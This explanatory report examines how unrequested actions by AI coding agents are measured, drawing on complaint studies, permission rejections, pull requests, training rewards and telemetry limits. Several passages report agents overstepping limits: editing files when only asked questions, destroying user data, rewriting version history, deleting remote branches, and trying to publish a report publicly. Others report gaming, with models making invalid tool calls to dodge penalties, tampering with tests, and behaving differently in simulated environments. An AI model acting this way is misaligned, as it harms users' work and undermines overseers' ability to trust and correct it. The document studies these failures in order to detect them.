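Tang and colleagues describe two common patterns of overreach. In one, the agent treats a question as permission to change something, as with the developer who asked why a slide was in landscape. In the other, it treats a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure or redesign part of the project.

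An action counts as a constraint violation only if it breaks an instruction that the user stated literally. In one example from the study, a developer asked for a minimal change to a database so that one column could hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. The study classes this as a constraint violation because the developer specified a minimal change. Without that instruction, the same extra work would presumably have counted as overreach.

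Some constraint violations are also unrequested actions, but many aren't. Agents in the study asked for confirmation after users had told them not to, ignored a request to reuse an existing to-do list, and declined to take a screenshot although they had a tool for it. In these cases, the agents did requested work the wrong way or didn't do it.

The study has no count of constraint violations that involved an unrequested action. Unrequested actions appear in about 10% of episodes if none did, and in about 49% if all did and none of those episodes also had the overreach label. The share could be even higher because an agent that misreads a request often does something the user never asked for, and 39% of the overreach episodes also carry the label for misread intent.

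The boundary between the labels isn't always clear either. One developer wanted help setting up passwordless login. The agent repeatedly changed the configuration of the service that stored the user accounts, and the developer said this had destroyed existing users' data. The model labeled the episode a constraint violation. But according to its description, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible. That means the developer hadn't stated it at the start, so the overreach label would fit at least as well.

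Stating an agent's limits seems to reduce overeager actions, at least in short test tasks. In the benchmark by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code took no overeager actions when the prompt declared what it was authorized to do. When the researchers removed only that declaration from the same scenarios, the rate rose to 17.1%. We therefore shouldn't conclude that agents violate stated limits more often than they overstep unstated ones.

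Unlike in those tests, users in real sessions often give many instructions over many turns, so the agent has more chances to violate one. Violations of explicit instructions are also easier to find in a transcript, because a user who complains can point to the rule they stated, and the model can then quote both messages. If the user had only assumed a limit, there may be no earlier message to quote.

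### Editors, terminals and trends

Constraint violations made up about half of the episodes in terminals and a third of those in editors, while overreach made up a somewhat larger share in editors. But terminal users complained less often per turn about both, because episodes were much less frequent in terminals, at 0.051 per user turn compared with 0.132 in editors. Multiplying the shares by these rates gives about 25 constraint violations per 1,000 user turns in terminals and 43 in editors. For overreach, the figures are about 4 and 15.

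The way people use the tools could explain part of this. A terminal user who refuses an edit at a permission prompt may see no need to write anything. Tang and colleagues point out that the agents and tasks also differed between the two groups. When they repeated the comparison using only SpecStory sessions, constraint violations still made up a larger share of terminal episodes, at 44.75%. The data source therefore can't be the whole explanation, but differences in the agents or tasks could be.

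Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell. Overreach also fell as a share of the remaining episodes. That decline was clear in editors but not statistically significant in terminals. Constraint violations rose as a share of episodes in both.

The share of episodes that are constraint violations can rise even when agents violate fewer constraints. Suppose an agent causes 100 episodes per 1,000 turns, 30 of them constraint violations, and later causes 50, 22 of them constraint violations. The share has risen from 30% to 44%, but the user sees fewer violations.

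The fall in episodes is large, and improved models probably caused at least part of it, but it does not prove that agents improved. Terminal sessions, which have fewer episodes per turn, became more common in the later months. Better undo controls could also reduce written complaints without any change in the agent.

Some of the variation probably comes from the users. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had a 51.9% chance of containing one, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Either a persistent problem in the project or a developer who complains readily could cause this.

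### Objections that users never wrote down

The study counts only breakdowns that the user wrote about, so it excludes cases where the user silently rejected the agent's output or fixed the code by hand. Selecting "No" at a permission prompt, pressing Undo or restoring a checkpoint doesn't count as an episode unless the user also sends a message about the problem. In the invented date-parser session, the agent took or proposed four unrequested actions. Only the library upgrade would probably count, because it was the only one the developer corrected in writing.

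The instructions for the first pass may have lowered the count of overreach further. The model was supposed to skip failures in work the agent had decided to do on its own, such as "self-initiated refactoring", which is a typical case of overreach. The model evidently didn't always follow this instruction, since the study contains more than 1,600 overreach episodes, but it may have left out others that users had complained about.

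The discarded records also suggest that users often don't object to unrequested actions. In the second pass, the model rejected 13,778 records and gave one main reason for each. For 14.97% of them, about 2,060 records, the reason was that the agent had done something unrequested but the user hadn't objected. That is more than the roughly 1,640 overreach episodes the study kept. The true number of these unchallenged actions is probably much higher, because the first pass had instructions not to record them.

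In those 2,060 records, some users will have been glad of the extra work, and others won't have noticed it. Some may have objected elsewhere in the session, in a passage the record doesn't quote. An analyst who counts only the unrequested actions that drew a recorded complaint would miss all of these records.

Lim and Neo tested one of the overreach patterns without relying on complaints. They cut off 100 real SWE-chat sessions partway through and had a model continue each one as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. The same model then judged whether the agent had changed any files. GPT-5.6 Terra changed files in 6 of the 100 continuations, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31.

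In one continuation, the simulated user asked how feasible a change was, and DeepSeek replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already implemented it. Other cases were less clear. A person who checked 10 of the judging model's verdicts disagreed with three, in which the agent had edited only comments or documentation. The person didn't think those edits were worth counting. Without them, only 55% of the cases the model flagged would have counted, after weighting for how the sample was drawn. But counting them is defensible, because a user who asked a question and found a changed document might well object.

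The continuations can't provide a rate for ordinary use, because the users were simulated and, unlike real users, asked only questions. They do show that some current models fairly often take actions nobody requested in situations that encourage it.

Users may also object to overreach without telling the agent. In 13.33% of the overreach episodes with a visible resolution, the user took over instead of having the agent fix the problem. That was the highest rate for any form of breakdown, and the overall rate was 5.52%. Tang and colleagues suggest that pressing an undo button is easier than explaining to the agent what to reverse.

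The 13.33% is based on few cases. Only 9.33% of all episodes had a visible resolution. If that share was similar for overreach, the 13.33% comes from about 150 episodes, of which about 20 ended in a takeover. The labeling instructions also counted giving the agent the correct code or answer in the conversation as a takeover, so not every takeover involved undoing something.

If the explanation about the undo button is right, many other users probably pressed it without mentioning it, so the study would undercount overreach. Yet the same researchers argue that overreach is one of the more completely observed categories, because it tends to provoke a written response, while users may quietly fix a small bug. Both could be true, since a user whose module the agent has rewritten will probably complain, but one who finds an unneeded file can delete it. The study would then overrepresent large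 overreach and miss many minor cases.

### Damage and serious harm

In 90.50% of all episodes, the user lost only effort or trust. Another 8.5%, or 1,372 episodes, damaged the code or some other system. Three-quarters of these affected the code the agent was working on, for example by breaking the build. In 18.51% of these, the damage was elsewhere in the project, such as when an agent committed work to the wrong branch. The rest involved the user's computer set-up (2.11%) or external systems (3.57%).

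Damage reached external systems in 7.82% of the damaging episodes in terminal sessions, compared with 1.60% in editors. Terminal agents more often deploy software, manage version history and call outside services, which probably explains the difference.

Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and five of those involved external systems. In most of the 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorized to do. In one, it finalized a release without confirmation. In another, it rewrote the project's version history and deleted uncommitted work.

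The 90.50% figure is probably somewhat too high, even for the episodes the study found. The labeling instructions reserve the "effort or trust" category for cases where nobody applied the agent's proposal to the project. But in one published example with that label, a developer asked whether a page could be split into several, and the agent apparently built infinite scrolling instead. The model's labels matched the researchers' least often on severity, and the boundary between wasted effort and reversible damage was one of the main points on which GPT-5.4's labels differed from Claude's.

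The figures also can't include damage that the user never noticed or mentioned. Tang and colleagues warn against treating the low rate of damage as evidence that the agents are safe, because users were catching problems before they spread.

From May to June 2026, Anthropic looked for serious harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, whether or not anyone had complained. It used only sessions from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

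One scale measured how severe the harm was. A 0 meant a fully reversible local action, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

If a user tells the agent to delete old customer records, the deletion scores high on both scales. If the agent deletes them while fixing a report, the harm is the same but the second score is low. Approval records can't be used to tell these cases apart, because the user may have approved the deletion in either one.

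Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In flagged auto mode sessions, where a classifier reviews actions, the figure was 2.4%. Anthropic says the rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

Neither percentage applies to all sessions, because both were calculated from flagged sessions only. If the safety system flags one in 1,000 manually approved sessions, about 63 of every million such sessions would be flagged and contain serious unrequested harm. If it flags one in 100, the number would be about 630. Anthropic doesn't publish the share it flags, and any harm in unflagged sessions would add to the total.

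The comparison between modes has the same problem. If the system flags 1% of manually approved sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates across all sessions are 0.063% and 0.072%, so auto mode looks slightly worse. The flag rates could differ this way if, for example, the system tends to flag sessions in which the classifier has blocked something. Those sessions would increase the auto mode denominator without adding any harm.

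The people and tasks probably differed as well. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so the people using it, or their employers, had chosen it. Anthropic recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users who follow that advice will use manual approval for work in which an agent could damage a production database. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

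Auto mode may still have benefits. The study of paid testers is better evidence than the flagged sessions that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The flagged sessions point in the same direction, but they can't show how much of the gap is due to the mode. They do show that manual approval doesn't prevent all serious unrequested harm.

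### Why the rejection rate doesn't reveal the share

It is tempting to take the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject as a rough measure of how often the agent does something unrequested. The calculation needs two more numbers. Let $u$ be the share of prompts in which the proposed action is unrequested, $d$ the chance that the user rejects an unrequested action, and $f$ the chance that the user rejects a requested one. The overall rejection rate is

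$$r = ud + (1-u)f$$

The share of rejections that concern unrequested actions is then $ud/r$.

Suppose 1% of prompts concern an unrequested action, and users reject 13.6% of those, the rate at which paid testers refused a dangerous command. If $r$ is 3%, 10,000 prompts produce 300 rejections. Of the 100 prompts that concern unrequested actions, users reject about 14 and approve about 86. The other 286 rejections concern actions the user had requested but didn't want in that form, perhaps because a command was wrong or an edit had a bug. Unrequested actions therefore account for less than 5% of the rejections.

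Both inputs are guesses, since the 1% is invented and the 13.6% comes from dangerous commands rather than unrequested ones. Participants in Yan's study of a simulated assistant refused about 60% of actions outside the task, although those prompts were much easier to understand. The table varies the two inputs and keeps the rejection rate at 3%.

| Unrequested share of prompts ($u$) | Chance of rejecting one ($d$) | Rejections that concern unrequested actions | Unrequested actions approved |
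|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.6% | 4.5% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 22.7% | 86.4% |
| 5% | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| 20% | 13.6% | 90.7% | 86.4% |

All five rows fit the published 3%. Unrequested actions could account for almost none of the rejections or for all of them.

The formula sets an upper limit on $u$, the share of actions that nobody requested. Users can't reject fewer than 0% of requested actions, so $u$ can't be larger than $r/d$, the overall rejection rate divided by the rejection rate for unrequested actions. With an overall rejection rate of 3%, the limit is 5% if users reject 60% of unrequested actions and about 22% if they reject 13.6%. If they reject only 3% of unrequested actions, the limit is 100%, which doesn't rule out any value of $u$.

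The rejection rate is also a poor way to tell whether an agent has improved. In the invented case, users reject about 2.9% of requested actions. If a new version stopped proposing unrequested actions, the overall rate would fall from 3% to 2.9%. If it proposed twice as many unrequested actions, the rate would rise to 3.1%. Changes that small could easily come from a different mix of users or tasks.

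Reading the rejected actions wouldn't solve the problem either. Let $p_R$ be the share of rejected actions that are unrequested and $p_A$ the share of approved ones. Then

$$u = r\,p_R + (1-r)\,p_A$$

With a 3% rejection rate, 97% of actions are approved. In the invented case, 4.5% of rejected actions and 0.9% of approved ones are unrequested. Unrequested actions are therefore five times as common among rejections, but about 86 of every 100 are among the approvals because there are so many more of them. A random sample of 1,000 approved actions would contain about nine unrequested ones, though chance could easily make it five or fifteen. A reliable estimate would therefore require reading several thousand approvals, along with the conversation before each one.

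Anthropic's test set of 52 overeager actions also can't show how common such actions are, because nobody randomly sampled the approvals. The set combines refused actions with others flagged afterwards, which is a reasonable way to collect examples for testing a classifier.

An unrequested edit that a setting allows without a prompt appears in neither $r$ nor $u$.

### What pull requests miss

Researchers often study pull requests because they are public and plentiful. Even a complete collection would omit four classes of unrequested action.

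| Class of action | Example | Where evidence may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or blocked | The agent proposes publishing an internal report on a public site | Decision log, transcript |
| Undone before the commit | The agent changes a presentation's format, and the user has it changed back | Transcript, checkpoint |
| Effect outside the repository | The agent uploads an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster | Transcript, the other system's logs |
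| Session without a pull request | The agent edits files in answer to a question, and the user closes the window | Transcript, if anyone kept it |

The example of a refused or blocked action comes from Anthropic. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and the auto mode classifier blocked the attempt. If the session later produced a pull request, the reviewer would have seen nothing unusual in the changed files.

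Pull requests also omit actions undone before the commit, because they show the difference between the project before and after. If the user commits an unwanted change and reverses it later, the history may contain both commits. But developers often combine their commits before merging, which removes that evidence.

Effects outside the repository are the most worrying gap, because they include some of the worst damage. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior includes an agent that deleted branches from a remote repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic also describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. None of these actions changes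 code that a reviewer would see.

Sessions that lead to no pull request are missing altogether, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that only some ways of working with an agent include one. The paper describes how researchers recognize agents' pull requests by signs such as the agent's name in the branch name, a label, or submission from the agent's own account. Someone who works with an agent in a terminal, commits by hand and opens the pull request personally may leave none of these signs. Studies that rely on them will therefore mostly cover agents that handle the whole process on their own, and miss many of the interactive sessions in which a user can refuse or undo something.

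*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) warns that projects that turn off pull requests disappear from the data, which biases what remains if those projects differ from others. It also warns that researchers may misjudge how carefully people review changes. If a developer reviews a change in the conversation with the agent or at a checkpoint, the pull request may contain no comments, and a study may count it as unreviewed. The analytics company Faros AI reported a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without review. According to the paper, that figure could keep rising as review moves elsewhere, even if somebody reviewed every change.

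Pull requests contain the unrequested changes that users kept, but the reviewer has to recognize them, usually without seeing the original request. An agent that writes both the code and the pull request's description may present an extra migration workflow as part of the task. Agents also sometimes skip or disable checks on their own work without permission, and the finished change may contain no sign of it.

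Counts based on pull requests also depend on how careful the users were. Suppose two teams use the same agent, and it makes 100 unrequested edits for each. If one team removes 90 of them before committing and the other removes 20, their pull requests will contain 10 and 80 unrequested edits respectively. A researcher who saw only the pull requests could conclude that the second team had a much worse agent.

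## What happens when acceptance and undo become training rewards?

Cursor uses records of how people respond to its coding agent to train Composer, the model behind the agent. It does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the model's outputs a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the reward comes from users' reactions, the records that a researcher might use to judge the agent also shape what it does.

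### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on user interactions. The editor records how users interact with the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from these interactions, turns them into rewards, and calculates how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Before releasing the new version, Cursor tests it to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. Users' reactions to the new version supply the data for the next cycle.

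The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because the data should come from the same version that Cursor is training. User reactions are noisy, and reactions to an older version would make training even harder. Most interactions are short enough for Composer to get feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a user deletes the edit the next day, the deletion presumably comes too late for that cycle.

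Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. Edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the baselines, the number of users or how long an edit had to last. If the changes are relative, a baseline of 80% of edits persisting would rise to 81.8%, and a baseline of 10% of turns drawing a dissatisfied message would fall to 9.7%. Faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

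These results describe an old model. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor has since released Composer 2 and Composer 2.5.

### Two gaps in Composer's reward

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward that a real attempt would often have earned. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

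Discarding examples can also make an agent look better than it is. Suppose an agent completes 90% of 80 easy tasks and 20% of 20 hard ones, for a total of 76 successes in 100 tasks. If it instead makes a broken call on every hard task and the data leave those tasks out, it succeeds in 72 of the remaining 80. The recorded success rate rises from 76% to 90%, although users get four fewer working results.

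In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid over-eager editing, but because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward, the incentive to hold back never reversed. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

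An agent that avoids risky edits could look very good in records of user decisions. It would make few unrequested changes, users would have little to reject or undo, and they would keep most of the edits it did make. A reward for restraint therefore needs a matching penalty for failing to do requested work. Anyone who takes a falling rejection rate as a sign of better behavior should also check whether the agent is still making as many edits.

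### When does a suggestion pay?

Cursor faced a simpler version of this problem with Tab, which has to decide whether to show an autocomplete suggestion at all. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the solution with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

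$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing the suggestion therefore pays only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. With a reward of $a$ for acceptance and a penalty of $c$ for rejection, the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{c}{a+c}$$

Withholding a suggestion earns zero, but training still encourages good suggestions because they earn more than zero. If $a$, the reward for an accepted suggestion, were also 0, the threshold would be 100% and the model would maximize its reward by staying silent. Cursor hasn't published the formula behind Composer's clarifying questions, but too little credit for good edits could have a similar effect.

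Tab's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion, among other things. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative, users accepted about 1% more suggestions than before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so nearly all of the reduction was in suggestions that users didn't accept.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how a newer Copilot model is scored on whether it holds back from editing. If the reference answer is to leave the code alone, any edit earns 0 and doing nothing earns 1. If the reference answer contains an edit and the model does nothing, another model judges whether that was acceptable.

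Microsoft also tested the model on recorded situations in which developers had accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion. After reinforcement learning, an intermediate version held back 2.23 times as often where developers had rejected the suggestion as where they had accepted it, up from 1.59 times before. For a model that held back at random, this ratio would be about 1. The improvement may be overstated because Microsoft had tuned the judging model on the same recordings. Still, a similar test could show whether a coding agent asks questions where they are needed or just does less work.

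### GitHub's attempt to learn from pull requests

Models also have trouble learning from finished code when to suggest an edit and when to hold back. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, which GitHub first trained on internal pull requests. The model tended not to edit unfinished code or the line the user was typing, and it often did nothing. It performed worse than a general language model without the extra training.

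GitHub's explanation is that pull requests leave out intermediate and abandoned edits, don't show when each change happened, and contain almost no cases in which the right decision was to make no edit. Having so few of those cases would normally make a model suggest too many edits, so it probably doesn't explain this model's caution. The lack of unfinished code is a more likely cause, because the model had few examples of how people change a half-written line.

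GitHub then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers. A smaller set of high-quality sessions produced better models than a larger, less carefully selected one. Training on these recordings gave GitHub its first model that outperformed the general ones. After developers complained about too many suggestions, GitHub added more examples in which the right answer was no edit. In Microsoft's newer model, such examples make up 45% of the first-stage training data.

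### Rewards for unrequested work

A reward based on users' reactions doesn't directly measure whether anyone requested the work. The table applies an invented reward to five actions, most of them from the date-parser session. The reward is positive for an edit that lasts and negative for one the user undoes.

| Agent's action | Requested? | User's response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the parser | Yes | Keeps the fix | Positive |
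| Writes a function the user later decides against | Yes | Deletes it | Negative |
| Adds a file of tests | No | Keeps it | Positive |
| Adds a configuration file | No | Restores the earlier state | Negative |
| Deletes a cache outside the project | No | Doesn't notice | None |

The reward discourages the configuration file but encourages the test file. If users often keep extra files, training will make the agent produce more of them. That may suit users who wanted the files, but it also affects those who kept them only because they didn't look.

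When a user does nothing, training can penalize an autocomplete suggestion but reward an agent's edit. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that trains on autocomplete decisions and records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A suggestion can therefore count as rejected because the user wasn't paying attention. When an agent has already written an edit to disk, an inattentive user leaves it there, and a reward for lasting edits counts that in the edit's favor.

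Tab's example rewards could encourage an agent to take actions the user didn't request. They give a positive average reward to any action with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. In Yan's study, people who were asked about every action approved 40.3% of the actions outside the task. At that rate, such an action would earn an average reward of about 0.15, so training would encourage it. To discourage these actions on average, the threshold would have to exceed 40%, which would also discourage requested actions with a lower chance of acceptance. The threshold would have to be even higher where people approve by habit.

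Rewarding larger amounts of code more directly encourages unrequested additions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for acceptance rate, which can favor many short, simple suggestions. It therefore began optimizing for other measures too, including the number of characters users accept and keep. But a longer suggestion can raise that number even if users keep the same share of it. An early version trained with reinforcement learning favored longer completions and added too many comments, so GitHub penalized unnecessary comments.

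When Microsoft added a bonus for responses with several edits, some models similarly learned to pad their responses with meaningless changes, such as trivial comments. Models trained with the bonus made a median of 1.41 edits per response, compared with 1.33 without it, but a judging model rated fewer of their edits acceptable. Microsoft dropped the bonus, though it cautions that the two groups of models also differed in other ways.

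The reward may not reflect effects outside the project's files. Persistent edits would not reveal the deleted cache, and follow-up messages would do so only if the user noticed and complained. If the rest of the turn earned a reward, training could reinforce the deletion too.

Alibaba's Qwen Team describes a training method with this weakness in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team had a model label users' reactions in 125,528 coding sessions. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Each label covered the agent's whole response to one user request. Training then made positively labeled responses more likely and negatively labeled ones less likely, and treated neutral ones as ordinary examples to imitate.

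If an agent fixes a bug and also deletes a cache, and the user moves on to the next task, this method trains the model to imitate both actions. Most complaints wouldn't correct the problem either. Execution errors accounted for 56.6% of the negative reactions and misunderstandings for 21.1%, so at most 22.3% were labeled as complaints about doing too much.

### Why acceptance becomes weaker evidence

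The Qwen Team argues that training on a substitute for what users want widens the gap between that substitute and what they want. In Yan's study, participants who had to decide on every action approved the phone call 88% of the time and the public post 21% of the time. Suppose an agent takes 100 unrequested actions, 50 as welcome as the phone call and 50 as unwelcome as the public post. At those rates, participants would approve about 54 of the actions and reject about 46.

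Now suppose training removes all the unwelcome actions and leaves the others unchanged. The agent then takes 50 unrequested actions, and users reject about six. This is an improvement, since the agent does less that users object to. But rejections of unrequested actions have fallen by 87%, while the actions themselves have fallen by only half, so anyone who measured progress by rejections would greatly overestimate it.

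After training, an approval is also almost no evidence that anyone asked for the action. In Yan's study, people approved about 94% of the actions that the task required. Before training, they were about 1.7 times as likely to approve a requested action as an unrequested one, but after training only 1.07 times as likely.

The numbers are invented, and Cursor hasn't published a comparable measurement for Composer. Training could also teach an agent to stay within the request if users consistently reject whatever goes beyond it. But the broken tool calls show that a model can shift toward behavior the reward leaves out. For example, if the reward tracked only edits made with the editing tools, an agent might learn to make risky changes through shell commands. Checking a sample of actions against users' requests could reveal this, as long as Cursor kept those judgments out of the reward.

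### Do real users catch what tests miss?

Cursor replies that reward hacking, meaning behavior that earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted, is harder to get away with when the users are real. In a simulated test, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Jackson and colleagues say real users are "less forgiving" because they are trying to get something done. They also argue that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who directs the agent.

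Simulated tests have well-documented problems. The Qwen Team trained models on programming tasks with automatic tests and found that the models sometimes passed by looking up existing solutions or tampering with the tests. On three sets of tasks, a model passed by cheating 28.57% of the time. After the team added quality checks and monitored the model's behavior during training, that fell to 0.56%, and legitimate solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that models can sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently in it.

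User feedback can also improve a model. The Qwen Team's method raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 54.2% to 59.8%. On the solved tasks, the model also improved slightly on all six kinds of behavior the team scored, including avoiding unnecessary work. Another model assigned those scores, so they are weaker evidence than the share of tasks solved.

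But users can notice failures that don't appear in the statistics. Two versions of Microsoft's Copilot model met the company's targets in live A/B tests, but its own staff then found that the models made suggestions too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. The staff were real users too, but they could describe what was wrong, while the A/B tests only counted reactions such as acceptances and dismissals.

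Those reactions also depend on the editor's interface. When Microsoft stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form, dismissals fell by 22.4%, although the model was the same. Training on dismissals could therefore reward or penalize the model for a change in the editor.

The reply is most convincing for failures that waste users' time, such as broken code or needless questions. But Composer's reward had encouraged excess questions, and Cursor found them by monitoring how often Composer made edits. Users don't object to unrequested actions that they like or never see, so there is no objection for the reward to record.

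Cursor expects its agents to work for hours between messages. Users will then give feedback less often, but it will be clearer because they will be judging a complete result. That should help Composer learn whether it finished the job, but unrequested actions will be harder to isolate because a single reaction may cover hundreds of tool calls.

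## What do privacy rules and missing records keep researchers from seeing?

Researchers need the request, the action and the user's decision from the same turn to tell whether the user rejected the action because nobody had asked for it. Most available records lack at least one of these, usually for privacy reasons, because requests and actions often contain source code, customer data or passwords.

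| Record | Request | Action | User's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, such as a dashboard of accepted edits | No | Totals by tool | Totals |
| Metadata, such as the GitHub Copilot traces | No | Tool name, timing and success | Cancelled turns, at least |
| Full logs on a customer's own server | Yes, if the customer turns this on | Yes, if the customer turns this on | Permission decisions, but few undos |
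| A vendor's privacy-preserving analysis | A model reads it, and researchers see categories | Same as for the request | Same, if the transcript shows it |
| Public opt-in transcripts | Yes | Yes, apart from removed secrets | Refusals, interruptions and written objections |

Researchers can read all three together only in the full logs and the public transcripts. Companies rarely share their full logs, and the public transcripts come from a small group of volunteers. SWE-chat has 589 users, while the Copilot traces cover 3.2 million but contain no requests.

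### Millions of sessions without a request

Liu and colleagues analyzed traces from a sample of 13.5 million Visual Studio and VS Code sessions from the first week of June 2026, all from US regions. The sample contains 95.1 million turns and about 775 million tool calls. For each call, the telemetry includes the time, the duration, the name of the model or tool, and whether the call succeeded. The researchers didn't collect prompts, file contents, model outputs, source code or tool arguments.

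The paper doesn't report how often users approved or rejected anything, or how often they cancelled a turn. Copilot's telemetry seems to record cancellations, because "User Cancelled Turn" is an input to a model that predicts how long a session will sit idle after a turn. The paper was written to help companies run these models efficiently, so the lack of approval figures doesn't mean that Copilot can't record them. Microsoft documents separate counters for accepted and rejected edits, as described earlier.

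The traces may record some refusals as failed tool calls, but the paper doesn't explain how Copilot logs a refused command. The success rate was close to 100% for tools that read or search files and roughly 73% for tools that run commands, build the project or edit files. Some of those failures may be refusals, but commands also fail for ordinary reasons, such as code that doesn't compile, so the failure rate can't be used as a rejection rate.

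Metadata is more useful for finding the denominator of a refusal rate. In about 20% of the 95 million turns, the agent used no tools, so the user had no action to refuse. A company that also counted refusals could divide them by the remaining 76 million or so turns.

Metadata can't show whether an action was within the request. If one user writes "fix the failing test" and another writes "why is this test failing?", the agent might read two files, edit one and run the tests in both sessions. The metadata could be identical, although only the second user got an edit they hadn't asked for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that without the text, they can't compare the resources a session used with the quality of the result. They plan to release a sanitized version of the traces, which will presumably have the same limitation.

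### What Claude Code leaves out by default

A company that uses Claude Code can collect the user's request, the agent's command and the user's decision on its own server, but the default settings leave out most of the first two. The log replaces the user's message with its length and omits the details of tool calls. The metrics include account and session identifiers by default, according to Anthropic. The default records therefore make it easier to identify who refused a command than to find out what the command was or whether anyone had asked for it. A company that wants to study the agent rather than its staff would need to add the missing details to the log and remove the identifiers from the metrics.

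Five settings restore the missing text.

| Setting | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The text of the user's messages |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | The agent's written replies (if unset, it follows the setting for user messages) |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Shell commands and other inputs to tools |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | The content that went into and came out of tools, if tracing is on |
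| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Complete requests to the model and its responses, including the whole conversation |

The first and third settings would be enough for the refused formatting command in the date-parser session, because the log would then contain the developer's request for a fix, the command and her refusal. Harder cases need more context. For example, whether an extra test file counts as unrequested can depend on the project's written instructions, which aren't part of any user message. The last of the five settings is the most likely to capture those instructions.

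That last setting cuts off each request or response at 60 KB unless the customer changes the limit. In the Copilot traces, the median model call had a prompt of 68,000 tokens. At about four characters per token, that is about 270,000 characters, more than four times the limit. If Claude Code requests are about as long, most of them would lose part of the conversation. Customers can avoid this by having Claude Code write the full text to files on disk.

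Logs can also be missing for some developers. An administrator can turn on telemetry for everyone and lock the server it goes to, but Anthropic warns that developers can still turn off the export of events unless the administrator locks that setting too. Without that second lock, a developer with no rejections in the log may have stopped sending events.

The transcripts on developers' machines are a possible temporary backup. Claude Code stores them as plain text and deletes them after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. A team that notices a strange rise in refusals in March will usually be too late to read the sessions from January.

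Even a complete log doesn't always show who wrote a request. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warns in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) that when people use Claude Code to start further agent sessions, messages written by a model can look just like messages typed by a person. This can hide work that goes beyond what the user asked for. If the first agent asks a second one to redesign a module that the user never mentioned, the second agent's log will show that it followed its instructions.

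METR checked 100 random, supposedly human-typed messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes, so the error rate for that person is probably below about 3%. It could be higher in a company where agents routinely start other agents.

### Whose sessions can the companies use?

AI companies receive the text of requests and tool calls because their models need it to respond. The type of account and the user's settings mainly determine what the companies may do with it afterwards.

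| Company | Sessions it may use for training | Main sessions excluded | Stated retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Free, Pro and Max accounts that allow it | Consumers who don't allow it, and business and API accounts by default | Five years with permission, normally 30 days without |
| GitHub | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts, unless the user opts out | Opt-outs, Copilot Business and Enterprise, enterprise-owned repositories | None in the announcement |
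| Cursor | Accounts with Privacy Mode off | Accounts with Privacy Mode on | With Privacy Mode on, model providers generally store nothing |

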